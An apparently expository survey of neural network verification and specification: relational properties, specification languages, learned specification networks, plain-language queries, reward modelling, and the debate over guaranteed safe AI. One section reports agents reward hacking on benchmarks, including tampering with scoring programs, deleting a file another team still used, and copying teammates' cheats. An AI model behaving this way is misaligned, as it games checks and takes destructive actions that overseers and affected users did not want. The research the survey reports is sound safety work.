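In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, Liu (2026) studies equations from control theory whose solutions include Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function decreases as a system moves, as energy does in the damped pendulum, which proves that the system settles down. Liu shows that bounding the residual from one side is enough to make the network itself a valid Lyapunov function, even if its distance from the exact solution is unknown.

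### Properties that compare several runs

A classifier has no equation to satisfy, and away from labelled examples there is no known answer to compare with its output, but one can still compare its outputs with each other. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why this requires several runs of the network. For instance, a counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, neither of which violates the property by itself.

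*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of global robustness that limits how much an output can change. For any inputs x and x̂ in a region Ω, if no coordinate differs by more than ε, the chosen output must not differ by more than δ. Requiring every two nearby inputs to have the same label would be too strong, because small steps connect any input to any other and the network would have to give them all one label.

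Boetius and Leue show how an ordinary verifier can handle such properties. A small hand-built network generates the pairs of inputs, two copies of the main network process them, and another hand-built network returns a non-negative number exactly when the outputs satisfy the condition. The verifier treats all of these as one network, much as it does when a rotation formula is placed before a classifier.

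But treating the copies separately gives loose bounds. In the small network from the first section, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1 in each run, so separate bounds show only that the two runs differ by at most 1. But if each input changes by at most 0.1 between runs, x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.2, and so does h1, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. An earlier verifier, RaVeN, tracks these differences through every layer. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, also splits the problem according to whether a difference is positive or negative.

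Of 817 problems, RaVeN settled 115 and SABRE another 204, leaving 498 unsettled. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons. For the image networks, Ω was only a ball around one image, with a radius of at most 12/256, so "global" robustness was checked only near that image. The exception was ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, where Ω came from the operating ranges in the original benchmark.

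### What the specification languages can express

Users also have to write these properties in a format that the verifier accepts. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format, as limited to linear constraints. Version 2.0, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, supports comparisons between several runs and gives access to a network's hidden layers. Its arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication, which is enough to express some of the conditions above. Others can be expressed if the network file includes part of the computation.

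| Condition | What it requires | Can version 2.0 express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy never rises | Squares of inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Expected label distance is small | Exponentials | If the network file includes the softmax |
| Expected error in a digit sum is small | Several runs and products of probabilities | If the network file includes the softmax |
| Residual is small everywhere | Derivatives of the network | If the network file computes them |
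| Global robustness | Two runs of one network | Yes |
| Every state has some safe action | "For every" followed by "there is" | No |

Deployed networks use rounded floating-point numbers, but many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so a property they have proved can fail when the network runs. Roy and colleagues also address this mismatch: in version 2.0, the user has to declare a network as real-valued to permit such proofs.

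CAISAR lets users write specifications that a verifier's own format cannot express. It does this by building a new network that includes the extra arithmetic or joins several networks together. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties written in physical units, with the conversion to the network's scaled inputs built in. PyRAT, one of the verifiers, had proved six of the properties in their usual form but only two in the new form before running out of time. The Python version of another verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported counterexamples to three true properties. CAISAR could also express two properties involving a pair of networks, but no verifier proved either. One required the networks to give nearly equal outputs, and every verifier timed out on it.

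In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) proved a downstream property of a complete but very simple system. A small neural network steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind, using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. They proved that the car never leaves the road under these assumptions.

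Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that this holds if the controller satisfies one condition. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings are both within 3.25 metres of the road's centre, the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The Vehicle language translated this condition into the network's scaled units, and Marabou proved that the network satisfies it. The 3.25 metres is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error, so the input set covers every reading possible while the car is on the road. It comes from the safety requirement rather than from test examples or norm balls.

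Vehicle can prove only what Marabou can, so it can't prove nonlinear conditions or conditions that combine "for every" with "there is". Daggitt and colleagues also say that their approach doesn't easily extend to vision or language, where nobody can clearly define a correct output.

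## Learned specifications and the difficulty of stating intended behaviour

When nobody can write a formula for the correct output, part of the specification can be learned instead. Researchers have tried using a trained network in place of the missing formula, using AI models to translate a plain-language request into a query for a verifier, and training a model on people's judgements to represent what they want. Only the last approach learns what the system should do. In the other two, a person still states the rule, and the learned part only determines what the words in it mean.

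### A network in place of a formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears ahead. A stop sign, like the human in Seshia and colleagues' example, has no formula over pixel values. Xie and colleagues therefore train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and use its answer inside the property. If f is the network that controls the car, the property for every image x is:

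if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

They call g a specification network. In their language, NESAL, such a property has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of which network runs on which input, and a condition on the outputs. Here the input condition is that f and g receive the same image, and the output condition is the if-then rule.

A specification network can also help define the input set. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but it usually reproduces images poorly if they are unlike its training data. A property can therefore be restricted to images that the autoencoder reproduces with an error of at most ε.

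Their tool checks a property by writing both networks as one set of constraints, with a variable for each neuron, and adding the requirement that the property fails. Marabou, the verifier that Daggitt and colleagues also used, then looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks for MNIST digits and German traffic signs. One property, a simpler version of the stop-sign rule, required the classifier f to output a certain class whenever a detector g reported that class. For traffic signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and g had three of 5. The tool proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks but found a counterexample in every digit task except one, which timed out. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic-sign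 images explains the proofs. However, the property would also hold if the detector never reported the class, and they give no accuracy figures for their detectors.

Xie and colleagues checked whether digit classifiers were always confident in their answers. The counterexamples from ordinary verification were often random noise, and none looked like the original data. When they restricted the property to images that the autoencoder could reproduce, they found the counterexamples much more meaningful.

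The main objection is that the proof's value depends on g's accuracy. If g detects a stop sign where there is none, the property requires braking for no reason, but a verifier may return that image as a counterexample, and a person can then see the mistake. If g misses a real stop sign, the property requires nothing of f, so the proof can succeed even though the car drives on. Such misses never appear as counterexamples, just as a learned perturbation set does not reveal the real conditions it leaves out. Since g is an ordinary neural network, it probably has adversarial examples of its own, including slightly altered stop signs that it fails to recognise. Verifying g first would require a formula for stop signs, and g was trained because there wasn't one.

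Xie and colleagues call adequate specification networks essential. They recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks. More people would then test the same g and should find more of its misses, though some would remain.

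### From plain language to a verifier's query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let users state the rule in their own words. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels can express this, because the beak is in a different place in each photograph. Their system therefore builds a separate query for each one:

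1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude".
2. An object detector that accepts descriptions in words, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. After a rejection, the system returns "unknown" and stops.
4. A program writes the specification. The input set contains every image that results from masking the pixels in the box, and the output condition is that the label stays the same.
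5. An existing verifier proves the specification or returns a counterexample.

Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of credit applicants. The two language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right object or attribute in 85% to 98% of requests and the right operation in 95% to 100%. Locating the object in a photograph was much harder, with success rates ranging from 23% in the worst setting to 55% in the best.

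At least one of the four settings found the object in 83% of cases, but achieving that rate in practice requires someone to pick the right setting each time. The user who approves the boxes could do this, but would have to look at up to four boxes for each photograph. Elboher and colleagues judged the results by hand and did not run a user study. They also describe, but did not implement, a version for sound recordings.

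A misplaced box is easier to catch than a fault in a specification network, because the user sees the box before the verifier starts. But the user approves only the box, and the specification can still differ from the request. In the beak example, the user asks for a correct classification, but the query only requires that the classification stay the same. The bird classifier has an accuracy of 74.58%, so for about a quarter of the photographs, a successful proof would show that the classifier keeps a wrong label. Checking the original label first would solve this problem. The box can also include background around the beak, and Elboher and colleagues plan to replace it with a more exact outline.

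### Learning from people's judgements

These methods need someone who can at least put the rule into words. The 2019 DeepMind post proposed learning specifications from evaluative feedback instead, but gave no method. When a reader of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, asked in the comments whether anyone had published more than the idea, nobody could cite any such work.

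However, DeepMind's safety researchers had published closely related work the year before. *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the DeepMind safety team, distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers want) from the design specification (the objective they give the system). It also describes a revealed specification (the objective that the system's behaviour implies). In AI alignment, the specification problem is the gap between the ideal and design specifications. Verification compares a model with the written specification, so it cannot detect this gap.

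A comment on the newsletter gives an example from ordinary programming. A student wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that each item in the output must be smaller than every later one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier would prove that it does. The student forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes learning the objective from people. They judge samples of an agent's behaviour, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, then adjusts the agent to earn a high predicted reward. If people choose between two samples a and b, a common way to fit the reward model r is to assume:

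P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If *a* has a score of 2 and *b* has a score of 1, the model predicts that people will choose *a* about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. People only have to recognise good behaviour, without defining it.

The predicted reward is the true value of a behaviour plus some error. The error tends to be small for behaviour similar to what people have judged, but it can be large elsewhere. Since training favours behaviour with the highest predicted reward, it also favours behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose a cleaning robot can sweep up dust, which has a true value of 8 and a predicted reward of 8.1, or push the dust under a rug, which has a true value of 1. If the people giving feedback saw only pictures of clean floors, the reward model might give the second behaviour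 a 9, and training would then favour it.

This resembles falsification, which uses gradients to search for the largest violation, except that here the search finds faults in the specification rather than in the model. More thorough training can therefore make the outcome worse, and a proof that the robot always scores at least 9 would not show that the robot behaves as intended.

Leike and colleagues' main remedy is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people see new behaviour and their feedback can correct the reward model's scores. This depends on people recognising bad results. For tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, Leike and colleagues suggest training other agents in the same way to help with the evaluation.

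### Current agents and unstated intentions

AI developers use the term reward hacking for when an agent gets credit for a task without doing what the task was for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Chinese news report on the same tests, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

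Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a cache of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion met the stated task, but hardly anyone who shared the cache would have wanted it. Other cases that Gray Swan counts, such as tampering with the scoring program, have less to do with incomplete instructions.

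Small differences between the leading models mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise, and the wording of the tasks can't explain it because the models faced the same scenarios. Some models evidently follow many more of an instruction's unstated requirements, which suggests that training can supply a good part of a missing specification. But the benchmark can count only the kinds of cheating its designers know how to recognise.

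Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Under this incomplete criterion, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Labelling a teammate's cheat "rejected" did little to prevent copying, and most agents who saw a cheat with that label still copied it. The agents read this feedback while working and did not train on it, so the result is not direct evidence against reward modelling. It suggests, however, that a verdict on one piece of work is a poor substitute for stating the rule behind it.

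### Kohli and Shah on whether the problem is new

In a podcast interview that came out in June 2019, about two months after the DeepMind post, Pushmeet Kohli explained the thinking behind it. His argument, as Wiblin and Harris (2019) published it in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, has three premises:

- Training data are a partial specification. Examples tell a machine what to do, but never completely, so the central question is whether it generalises as people intended.
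- Software engineering has faced this problem before. Operating systems used to crash far more often, and decades of work on testing and verification made failures rare. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers now have good tools that prove it for many programs.
- Near-term and long-term problems are alike at root. Making a classifier consistent with its specification and aligning a very powerful system with human values are, at a basic level, similar tasks.

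According to Kohli, it is easier to calculate how a neural network transforms a whole set of inputs than how ordinary software does, because neural networks consist of a few simple operations.

In his reply in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah says he likes the analogy with programming and that it has shaped much of his own thinking, but he disagrees that the problem is familiar. Mistakes by advanced AI could be extremely harmful. The same is true of traffic lights, but Shah guesses that engineers can formally state a traffic light's safety constraints, perhaps including that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time. Nobody can formally state what people want from advanced AI, which Shah considers "a qualitative difference from previous problems".

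Kohli concedes much of this. A system for one narrow domain needs only a limited specification language, but a general agent could in principle work on any problem, and he doesn't know what language would be adequate for it. Human language is the obvious candidate, but a machine might have different concepts from ours. He also says that "you can only verify what you can specify", and considers deciding what to verify more critical than verifying it.

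Kohli's software examples support Shah's point. That a program stops is easy to state but hard to prove, so the success of those tools shows progress in proving properties but is little evidence about properties that nobody can write down.

However, less advanced AI can also lack a formula for its intended behaviour. In the interview, Kohli agrees that one can check a network against an equation but has no comparable way to check its concept of a cat. The same is true of its concepts of stop signs and beaks, so many existing systems already differ from traffic lights in the way that matters to Shah. This supports Kohli's premise that near-term and long-term problems are alike, but it weakens his comparison with software.

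Inspecting counterexamples, approving boxes and correcting a reward model are ways to work without a formula for the intended behaviour, but they all require someone to notice an error in time. That is easy to arrange when the error is a misclassified bird, but it may be impossible for an advanced AI system whose first serious mistake is catastrophic.

Kohli also predicted that better language processing would help with plain-language specifications but would not solve the problem of grounding, which is whether the machine connects words to the right things in the world. Elboher and colleagues' results fit this prediction well. Their language models parse nearly every request, but their detector finds the right object only 55% of the time.

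### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues that advanced AI needs formal guarantees despite these difficulties, because tests alone can't give enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

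This partly answers Shah, because a safety specification only has to exclude unacceptable effects, which may be much easier to state than everything people want. Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car in a crosswind already has this structure on a very small scale. Its world model is the car's motion plus limits on wind and sensor error, and its safety specification is that the car never leaves the road.

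In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software against stated properties, argues against relying on such proposals. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

One of his objections is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than he thinks verifiers can usefully handle. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was less than a tenth of that size. He also dismisses proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. The new specification format requires users to declare this mismatch but does not remove it.

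A defender could reply that the proof need not cover the AI's weights, because the AI could write ordinary software for a verifier to check. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours this but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the things machine learning does best, so people will keep using it and will still have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think that an AI restricted to being a tool would stay one. Someone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action as a robot command and carrying out that command.

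Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that requiring a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what all the DNA in the human body is.

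The crosswind example avoids this difficulty because its world model is short enough for a person to read and question. The DNA proposal is infeasible because we don't know enough biology, and better verifiers would not change that. Even for the car, a proof can't establish that the wind never changes by more than 1 unit per time step, so someone has to measure it.
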